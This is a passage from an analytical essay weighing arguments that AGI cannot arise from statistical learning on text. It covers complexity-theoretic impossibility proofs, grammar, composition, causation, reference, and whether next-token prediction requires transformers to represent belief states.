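One reply to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved versions of it around 1989. A network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, some network should be able to approximate it.

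Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem gives no way to find this network, and that training on limited data may never reach it. They add that the theorem covers only fixed functions over a bounded range, whereas new kinds of situation keep arising in nature. They are right that the theorem can't prove that training will produce intelligence. They also claim that in a non-ergodic world there may be no stable function to approximate, but in the gamble, the function from a player's wealth to the possible results of the next round is stable.

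Another reply comes from physics. David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Since the brain is a physical system, a computer should be able to simulate it.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the brain's equations and its exact starting state. This would require describing roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a description or could take the measurements needed to produce one. They also argue that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and so couldn't forecast an open environment. But the person whose brain it copied can't forecast one either, and a simulation that did everything that person does would be just as intelligent.

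In their answer to Deutsch, they concede that their view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. They deny only that anyone could obtain the necessary models in practice. A complex system's behaviour might be computable for someone who already knew its equations and starting state. This makes AGI unlike the halting problem, where knowing everything about a program and its input still wouldn't give anyone a method that works in every case.

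Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, had already criticised the book for mixing these two kinds of impossibility. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, he separates the claim that nobody now knows how to model complex systems from the claim that no method could ever exist. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim but support it with evidence about what people now know, in phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics". To rule out new mathematics, they appeal to the judgement of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

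Even a genuine mathematical impossibility may matter little in practice. Another of Landgrebe and Smith's examples is the n-body problem, in which several bodies attract one another by gravity and no general formula gives their paths. Simon notes that the problem can't be solved exactly even for three bodies, but that approximations were accurate enough for NASA's DART and OSIRIS-REx missions to reach their asteroids. The brain may be far harder to approximate than an orbit. We could only find out by seeing how well approximations of the relevant abilities work, because a proof that exact solutions don't exist doesn't show how good approximations can be.

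### Does intelligence require a copy of a brain?

Even if nobody ever gets an accurate model of a human brain, that would rule out AGI only if building AGI required such a model. Developers of language models fit a network to text and test what it can do, without starting from a model of the brain.

Simon thinks Landgrebe and Smith confuse copying a particular brain with making another system of the same general kind. Forecasters may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a system could have human-level intelligence without matching any particular person. Simon accepts that someone would still have to show that such a system is possible.

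Rapaport makes a similar distinction between simulation and emulation. One system simulates another if it gets the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also gets them in the same way. A pocket calculator simulates a child doing sums without emulating the child. Rapaport argues that AI needs only simulation, at a level anywhere within the wide range of human ability.

Landgrebe and Smith reject other routes to AGI in the book. In 2026 they further argue that intelligence needs the whole system, because psychiatric illness and psychoactive drugs cause harm even though they disturb only part of the brain's functioning. This is good evidence that a human brain depends on its parts working together, but it doesn't show that a system built differently would need the same parts. A bird can't fly without its feathers, but people learned to fly without understanding feathers, as the computer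 scientist Edward Fredkin remarked in a line Rapaport quotes.

In a 2023 response to Anders Søgaard's claim that language models can understand language, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machines can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast does the weather. But people rely on forecasts because a partial model can be good enough for a purpose. Whether a partial model of the mind could be intelligent depends on what it leaves out.

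### How people cope

If fitted models fail because the world is non-ergodic, we need to explain why people don't. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But the brain is also shaped only by the past, through evolution in earlier environments and through experience since. If it can cope with the world without an accurate model of it, then such a model isn't necessary for coping with the world.

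Simon argues that people cope with hurricanes partly by using flawed computer models. If flawed models are enough for coping, a machine could cope with them too. If they aren't, people don't really cope with hurricanes. Rapaport says much the same about driving. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as only a mathematical proof could guarantee, even though human drivers crash. Rapaport thinks a fair test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

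Landgrebe and Smith could give a better reply, which is that a brain copes because it is itself a complex system, whereas a computer is a "logic system" whose behaviour can be fully described by equations. Simon considers this possibility and doubts that it rules out computers. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, yet they form patterns that are arguably complex in all seven ways. Training a neural network also has some of these features. The network's weights keep changing, and gradient descent can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts, which makes the process non-ergodic.

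These examples show that a system that runs on exact rules can behave in complex ways, but not that this complexity would make it intelligent. Simon also doubts that the brain has all seven features, since scientists disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is, and he considers how brains use their complexity an open question. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith mention neither Simon nor Rapaport, and they don't explain how brains do what fitted models can't.

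### A proof about computing time

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so that some program behaves like a person. They then claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from examples would take an impossibly long time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of situations and what people did in them. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet, but the finished program has to fit within a size limit. With some reasonable probability, the method has to produce a program $A$ that does slightly better than chance:

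$$\Pr_s\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a situation described in $n$ bits, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the score a program would get by guessing. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. If there are two possible behaviours, only one is right, and the margin is $1/n^2$, a program would need to score only 50.01 per cent on 100-bit situations.

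The proof compares Ingenia's task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of paired data and must decide whether a small, efficient program predicts the data perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists think have no fast solution.

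Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it several times on the data from the puzzle and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best one clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If none did, there is no perfect program. This would solve the puzzle quickly, but the puzzle has no quick solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist.

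A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. If the running time doubled with every extra bit, a 20-bit situation would take about a million steps and a 100-bit one about $10^{30}$. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that today's systems are "decoys" that only look human-like, and that a system like a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. They apply the same reasoning to individual abilities such as language and problem-solving.

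### What the proof assumes about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, while the proof runs it on whatever data come from the puzzle. A method could learn human behaviour very well and fail on those data, in which case there is no contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same letter for both distributions, which makes the switch easy to miss. They have instead shown that no fast method can learn every distribution that a computer can efficiently generate. Computer scientists have known for decades that some computable functions are too hard to learn from examples.

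Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce random strings of letters. Guerzhoy's examples of unlearnable cases include data scrambled by a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour contains anything as hard to learn.

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", an image collection. The mathematics is unchanged, so the same argument would prove that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is lighter or darker than mid-grey.

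The networks that first did well on ImageNet had an inductive bias suited to images. Some other bias might suit human behaviour, and nobody has proved otherwise. One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones that scramble data. Guerzhoy replies that if the training data include the working on the paper, learning may become much easier. Without the working, the problem may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, just as nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

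This objection defeats the proof as it stands, and van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. Guerzhoy claims only that they haven't shown that a machine can't learn human behaviour in a reasonable time. He doesn't claim that it can, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

A further problem is that their conclusion about today's systems is compatible with very good performance. They say that however much AI improves, it will be wrong in exponentially many situations. 100 bits can describe $2^{100}$ different situations, so a system that was right in 99 per cent of them would still be wrong in about $10^{28}$.

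Children also learn to speak and act like the people around them, from examples far messier than Ingenia's. Either human behaviour isn't one of the hard cases, or children start with an inductive bias that makes learning it manageable. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution took a very long time to produce that bias. But the theorem doesn't measure how long engineers would need to find a bias that works, and engineers have a vast record of what people have said and written, which evolution lacked. How much that record helps depends on how much of people's thinking can be recovered from their text.

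## Which kinds of structure might statistics over text miss?

Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have long argued that counting patterns in text can't recover everything people know. Their main examples are the rules of grammar, how people build new thoughts from familiar parts, the difference between a cause and a coincidence, and the link between words and what they stand for.

### Grammar

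In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers accept the first as grammatical and reject the second. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that a statistical model would rule out both "on identical grounds", and so would miss the grammatical difference that speakers recognize.

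A model that only counts, using the frequencies of past word sequences as its probabilities, gives every new sequence a probability of zero. But Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that Chomsky tacitly assumed all statistical models work this way. Statisticians already had methods for reserving some probability for unseen events, including one by Alan Turing and I. J. Good that appeared in 1953.

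Pereira tried the two sentences on a very simple model, which predicts each word from the previous one by way of a hidden class:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c=1}^{16}p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a word, $y$ is the next word, and $c$ is one of 16 classes. The model learns the classes from newspaper text by grouping words that appear in similar contexts, so a class may come to resemble adjectives or plural nouns. It can then give "colorless green" a sensible probability even if the pair never occurred, because words like "colorless" often come before words like "green". For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the model has to learn only about 320,000 numbers, while a table of all word pairs has 100 million entries. The model assigned Chomsky's grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than that of the reversed one.

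In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model without classes. He trained it on books from 1800 to 1954, so that they couldn't contain Chomsky's example, and it still gave the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the ungrammatical one.

These results refute the claim about all statistical models, but Pereira's model falls far short of capturing English grammar because it uses only the previous word to predict the next. Chomsky separately objected to models that use a fixed number of previous words. English speakers say "I never, ever, ever fiddle" but "She never, ever, ever fiddles", and with enough repetitions of "ever", the subject will be too far back for such a model to use in choosing the verb's form. Norvig accepts this criticism of word chains but notes that it doesn't apply to some other probabilistic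 models, such as grammars with a probability attached to each rule.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) think many linguists still judge modern networks by the failings of word-chain models. They argue that learning from strings of words doesn't limit a system to representing strings, any more than learning language from sounds limits people to representing sounds. In one of their examples, English speakers turn "The bird that can sing has left" into a question by moving "has", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A learner that has seen only simple sentences could equally guess that the first auxiliary moves, producing "Can the bird that sing has left?" In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that an older type of network learned this wrong rule. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues got networks to learn the right one from the same data by changing the training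 objective. The data fitted both rules, so which one a network learned depended on the learner's inductive bias.

Fluent writing is weak evidence that a model has learned such rules, since memorised constructions could in principle explain much of it, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out. Researchers therefore often use minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one crucial word, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers. On BLiMP, a standard set of English minimal pairs, the best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. The median score was above 85 per cent for every kind of agreement, but below 75 per cent for several phenomena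 in which grammar interacts with meaning, such as which nouns a pronoun can refer to.

Most of these results come from small, old models. Nearly a third are for BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the studies focus heavily on English. In the results that Graichen and colleagues gathered from 113 languages, accuracy dropped by about seven percentage points with each step down a scale that rates languages by how much digital material they have. This suggests that some of the gaps reflect a shortage of text.

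Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, reach a much more negative conclusion. They gave o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, 26 prompts. When they asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it produced a strange but grammatical one. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. Given 16 sentences, it rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also three of the five that Murphy and colleagues counted as grammatical.

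One of those three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a painting. Many English speakers would probably reject it too. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they had no human scores for comparison, so it is hard to tell which of these answers a typical speaker would have got right.

Most of the prompts also asked the model to talk about grammar, which is a different skill from using it. Lupyan (2025) objects in *Large language models have learned to use language* that his five-year-old speaks very competently but can't draw a syntactic tree, one of the tasks that o3-mini-high failed. In an informal test, Lupyan asked adults and GPT-5 for grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible. Judges found the two sets equally meaningless and couldn't reliably tell which sentences came from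 GPT-5. Futrell and Mahowald report that newer models did well on a prompt by Murphy and colleagues about an invented word, "glart", but this is a poor retest because the string they quote has five words and the published one that o3-mini-high got wrong has six.

The failures may still reveal weaknesses in how models reason about language. But the results on minimal pairs are hard to explain if statistical learning can't pick up syntax, and Chomsky's argument gives no reason to think it can't.

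### Composition

In a 1988 paper in the journal *Cognition*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity. They explained it by proposing that thoughts have parts, much as sentences do, and that a part keeps its identity when it moves to a different position. The neural networks of the time had no such parts. A network could be trained to handle both thoughts, but just as easily to handle only one, so Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks couldn't explain why people who can think one can always think the other.

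Counting could easily miss this structure. If "John loves Mary" appears a thousand times in the training text and "Mary loves John" never appears, their counts are very different even though they use the same words. Adding up word vectors has the opposite problem, because it makes the two sentences identical. If "John", "loves" and "Mary" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), both sentences add up to (1, 1, 1), which doesn't show who loves whom. Transformers avoid this by including information about each word's position, so the two sentences produce different vectors. But a network that can tell the sentences apart won't necessarily apply what it learns about John as the lover to John as the loved one.

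In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks could use a word in combinations they had not seen in training. They trained the networks to turn commands such as "run twice" into sequences of actions. The networks saw "jump" only on its own, and were then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The network that did best on this test got about 1 per cent of these commands right.

Lake and Baroni reported a much better result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). They first taught 25 people an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. After 14 examples, the participants had to work out what 10 new combinations meant, and they got 80.7 per cent right.

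Lake and Baroni then trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks like this one. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so the network had to work them out from the examples each time instead of memorising them. It scored 82.4 per cent on the test that people took. It had also practised on answers with typical human mistakes, so its score was close to theirs partly by design. But it failed other tests that required longer sequences of actions or more complex sentence structures than it had practised.

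A network can therefore be systematic without built-in symbols, at least within the range of what it has practised. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that it became systematic only because its training rewarded systematicity, and that people's thoughts are systematic without such training. The experiment also doesn't show whether ordinary text provides enough practice of the right kind. GPT-4, which had learned mostly from text, failed the same task 42 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the task.

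Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis used letter puzzles to find a similar weakness in GPT models, according to Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*. If "abcd" becomes "abce", then "ijkl" should become "ijkm". The models handled such puzzles well in the normal alphabet but did worse when the researchers reordered it or replaced the letters with symbols. People still did well after these changes. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are evidence that language models had not yet learned to do this, rather than that they cannot.

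### Cause

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question about cause, which he ranks as rungs of a ladder. The first rung is seeing, such as asking how likely rain is when the barometer is low. The second is doing, such as asking what would happen if someone forced the needle down. The third is imagining, such as asking whether yesterday's picnic would have gone ahead if it hadn't rained. Pearl argues that data from a lower rung don't in general answer questions on a higher one.

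Two variables are enough to show why. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time, and that they agree 80 per cent of the time:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X may cause Y. In that case, someone who sets X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8. But if Y causes X, changing X does nothing to Y, so the probability stays at 0.5. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks an intervention,

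$$P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))=0.8\quad\text{or}\quad 0.5$$

The table is the same in both cases. A model that learned it perfectly would reach the lowest possible log loss, about 1.19 per pair, and still couldn't tell which answer was right. More observations of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a bigger network. (A hidden third variable that influenced both X and Y could also produce the table, and setting X would again leave Y at 0.5.)

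Experiments can answer the question about doing but still leave the question about imagining open. Suppose they show that Y equals 1 in 80 per cent of cases when X is set to 1, and in 20 per cent when X is set to 0. At least two mechanisms would produce exactly these results. In the first, Y copies X, but a random fault reverses it in 20 per cent of cases. In the second, Y copies X in 60 per cent of cases, is stuck at 1 in another 20 per cent, and is stuck at 0 in the rest. If X and Y were both 1 in a particular case, would Y have been 0 if X had been 0? Under the first mechanism it certainly would, because there was no fault in that case. Under the second, the chance is 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent, because Y might have been stuck at 1.

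This is a serious objection to learning causes from a table of observations, but text also includes people's reports of their experiments. If the training text contains many reports that begin "We set X to 1, and Y was", and 80 per cent of them continue with "1", then a model that predicts 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 on that word, while one that predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Training therefore favours the right answer to a question about what happens when someone sets X to 1, even though the model never set X itself. Text also contains a great deal of advice, instructions for repairs, and arguments about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

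Pearl's point still applies to whatever nobody has written about. To predict the result of a new intervention, a model has to reason from what it has learned about other causes, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) includes causation among the subjects on which language models regularly draw reasonable conclusions. He cites a 2023 study by Kıcıman and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. It was right 97 per cent of the time, 13 percentage points better than earlier methods. GPT-4 had an advantage because plenty of text already explains relationships such as the effect of altitude on temperature. The researchers also found signs that it had memorised part of the test data.

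Also in 2023, Jin and colleagues removed this advantage by calling the variables A, B and C. They told models which variables were correlated and asked which causal claims followed. Such puzzles can have an answer because, with three or more variables, some patterns of correlation rule out some arrangements of causes. All 17 models scored close to chance. They did much better after extra training on these puzzles, but their scores fell when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording.

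These two studies suggest that the models of 2023 were good at using causal facts from their training text but poor at working out causes from abstract descriptions. The studies are weak evidence about today's models, but changing the names is still a good way to distinguish the two abilities.

A further experiment shows that a system can learn how to discover causes by imitating a fixed record of experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the actions of an expert that first experimented on a small system of variables and then used the results to reach a goal. During training, the network only predicted the expert's next action. When the researchers then let it act in systems with causal links that had never occurred in its training data, it ran experiments, found the links and used them.

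### Reference

The objection about reference is that a system could learn every relation between words without learning what any of them are about. In 1990, the psychologist Stevan Harnad compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things those words refer to. He used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols get connected to things.

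Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

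The octopus does well at small talk. When A describes building a catapult for coconuts, it can reply that this is a great idea, because B often said such things. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and it has no useful advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, however clever it is.

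The story combines a claim about what the octopus can do with a claim about what its words mean. Bender and Koller supported the practical claim by asking GPT-2, an early language model, what to do about the bear, and its replies were useless. But the octopus has only two people's messages to learn from, whereas today's models are trained on a great many descriptions of bears, sticks and how to fight a bear with a stick, and can give sensible advice on the problem. The practical claim is therefore strongest for knowledge that people seldom write down, such as how hard to grip a wet stick.

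Defenders have answered the claim about meaning in two ways. One is that people often use words for things they have never encountered. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but we can refer to him because our use of the name goes back, through other people, to those who did. Cappelen and Dever (2021) and Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) suggest that a language model's words could refer in a similar way, through the community whose text it learned from.

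Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that deference isn't enough, because a speaker's intentions settle which of several meanings a word has. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal there. The object is actually a sports bat, and everyone else assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. They argue that a language model has no such intentions, so nothing settles what its words mean.

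Pereira had already described how context can separate the senses of a word without reference to intentions. If "bank" appears near "stocks" and "bonds", it probably doesn't mean a river bank. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that context helps a listener work out which meaning is likely but doesn't explain what makes that meaning the right one. Their conclusion is still compatible with a model being very capable. A calculator can do sums correctly without having intentions, and they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output.

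The other answer is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. From text, a system can learn that north is opposite south, and that turning right from north leads to east. These relations alone don't settle which way north is, because they would still hold if someone rotated the whole map. But anyone who knew them would need only a few examples to work out the other directions. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They showed text-only models a few small grids, each labelled with a direction, and then asked about directions missing from the examples. The largest version of GPT-3 could often name them, even when the grids were rotated, while smaller models did much worse. This suggests that the largest model had already learned from text how the directions relate to one another.

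Children learn from more than text, since they also see and touch things, move around and get feedback from caregivers. In *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, van Dijk (2025) discusses the objection that a child couldn't learn a language just by listening to the radio. He accepts that models and children learn very differently, but argues that models can still show what is learnable from text. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn from form alone, so it doesn't cover the many current systems that also train on images.

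Leaving things out of text can help a learner. Rothschild points out that 30 seconds of low-quality video takes up about as much storage as the whole of *War and Peace*. The novel records mostly what people care about, rather than every flicker of light as the video does. He argues that this compression makes general reasoning practical for language models. But it also limits a reader to what the writer thought worth mentioning.

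Of the four objections, only the one about composition has much to do with averaging, because adding up word vectors can erase who did what to whom. Chomsky's argument about grammar is aimed at models that can't assign probability to anything new. Both concern structure that is in the text but that a poor learner might miss. The objections about cause and reference concern what text contains, so they would apply even to a model that predicted its training data perfectly without blending anything. How far they count against language models depends on how much a system can work out about the world from what people have written.

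## Why might accurate prediction require a model of what produced the data?

Ilya Sutskever thinks that people's writing reveals a great deal about the world, and that a system must learn this to predict the writing very well. In March 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He didn't deny that this is statistics, but he argued that because thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what people write, a good enough predictor could deduce them from the text.

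Ilya Sutskever's best-known example comes from *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of his conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. On the last page of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues, the detective is about to say the criminal's name. Anyone who can reliably predict that next word has in effect solved the case. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and said that more accurate prediction recovers the world behind the text at a higher resolution.

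*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, replaces the detective with a physics professor who pauses before answering a student's question. It argues that if an AI can predict the professor's answer when no one has given that answer before, it can reason about physics at least as well as the professor can. That's hard to disagree with, but the argument gives no reason to expect that training will produce a predictor that good.

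Patel asked whether a system that learns to predict people can do more than copy them. Sutskever replied that one could ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, a good enough predictor might extrapolate from ordinary people to this imaginary one, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This claim is bolder than the one about the detective, because the training text contains no words from such a person that could be used to correct the prediction.

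### Prediction and compression

Sutskever's argument relies on an exact link between prediction and compression. A program that gives the next token a probability of $p$ can store that token in about

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits, as long as whoever unpacks the file has the same program. If "tick" had a probability of 0.1, it takes 3.3 bits, and at a probability of 0.5 it takes one. Added up over a text, this is the training loss measured in bits, so lowering the loss and shrinking the file are the same task. (A fair comparison also counts the size of the program, or a model that had memorised the whole text would win.)

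Sutskever told Huang that to compress data really well, a system must extract "all the hidden secrets" in it. He mentioned an early OpenAI experiment in which a small network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The network was trained without labels for sentiment, but one of its units came to track whether a review was positive or negative.

Some hidden facts improve prediction much more than others, so a model can predict well without learning all of them. A reviewer's opinion affects the choice of words throughout a review, so a model that tracks it makes slightly better predictions throughout. In a detective novel, the murderer's identity may matter for only a few words. Suppose there are eight equally likely suspects, and the novel has 100,000 tokens with a loss of three bits each. Working out who did it would reduce the total loss by three bits out of 300,000, or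 0.001 per cent. A model could therefore come extremely close to the lowest possible loss without knowing who did it. The ability to follow a plot would also improve predictions in other passages and other books, so it matters more than this example suggests, but training still favours it only as much as it improves predictions overall.

Sutskever has since said, in a second interview (Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, 2025), that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

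### The training objective and the processing

Knowing a model's training objective can't settle whether the model reasons, and it reveals little about how the model makes its predictions. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) by comparing training with evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone adding two numbers carries digits without thinking about either goal.

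Alexander's example is a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. Claude represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a spiral in six-dimensional space, and compares such numbers by rotating the spiral. This method would be hard to guess from the training objective.

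None of this shows that the processing is good. Alexander thinks that it "probably looks like a world-model", but an objective that doesn't specify a method allows crude methods as well as good ones. We therefore need to know what the best possible predictor has to keep track of.

### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) answer this question in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* using computational mechanics, a theory developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. One of their examples is a source that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as in 010011010.

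A predictor that knows this rule still has to work out where in the cycle the source is. At the start, each of the three steps has a probability of one third. After each token, the predictor updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the example of Ann and Ben, except that the source also moves on to its next step:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

Here $\eta$ is the belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state. For each hidden state, the table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of producing the token $x$ and moving to each possible next state. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

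Suppose the predictor has received "10". Either the 1 was the fixed 1 and the 0 was the random bit, or the 1 was the random bit and the 0 was the fixed 0. Both are equally likely, so the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. If the predictor has received "01" instead, the 0 can't have been the random bit, because a fixed 0 would have followed it. The tokens must therefore be the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, and the random bit comes next.

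| Seen so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after "10" and after "01". But the token after that is 1 with probability 3/4 following "10", and is always 0 following "01". Anything that predicts the whole future therefore has to distinguish the two cases.

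To reach the lowest loss at every position, a next-token predictor needs all the information from the past that will help predict any later token, even though it only predicts one token at a time. Suppose two histories give the same probabilities for the next token, but if that token is 0, the one after it must be 1 following the first history and 0 following the second. Losing the distinction between the histories doesn't affect the network's prediction of the next token. But if that token is 0, the network can't tell whether 1 or 0 comes after it, so its loss rises one step later.

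Predicting data can also require more states than producing it. The source has only three hidden states, but a predictor that starts observing it at an unknown point needs seven belief states to cover every sequence it might see. In chess or Othello, the position on the board determines which moves are legal, so the belief state is the position.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries information forward only in a running state. At the lowest possible loss, that state must provably contain all the relevant information. Shai and colleagues say the implication is much less obvious for transformers. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens at every step, so it could in principle drop a distinction and work it out again later. Experiments are needed to find out whether real transformers keep belief states.

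### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states and three tokens. The belief states of this source form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, inside a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one hidden state. At each position in the text, the network's activity is a list of 64 numbers. The researchers fitted a linear probe from those numbers to the belief states, and the fractal appeared in the probe's output.

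A probe with 64 inputs might produce the fractal by accident, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell. A probe fitted to 20 per cent of the cases also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states, pairing each with the wrong input, the probe put every point in the middle of the triangle.

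These results still don't rule out that the network tracked only its next-token predictions, because for this source the distances between predictions closely follow the distances between belief states. The researchers therefore used a harder source, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the true belief states predicted the distances between the network's internal representations of them with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, while distances between next-token predictions did so with an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

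The harder source also tests the "strong" parrot claim that statistics about which tokens occur together explain everything a model does. Any two tokens from this source are uncorrelated, so a model that counted only pairs would predict 50/50 every time, with a loss of one bit per token. A predictor that has identified the current position in the cycle still loses one bit on each of the two random bits but can predict the third with certainty, so its average loss is two thirds of a bit per token. To reach that average, it has to use a relation among three tokens that no table of pairs contains.

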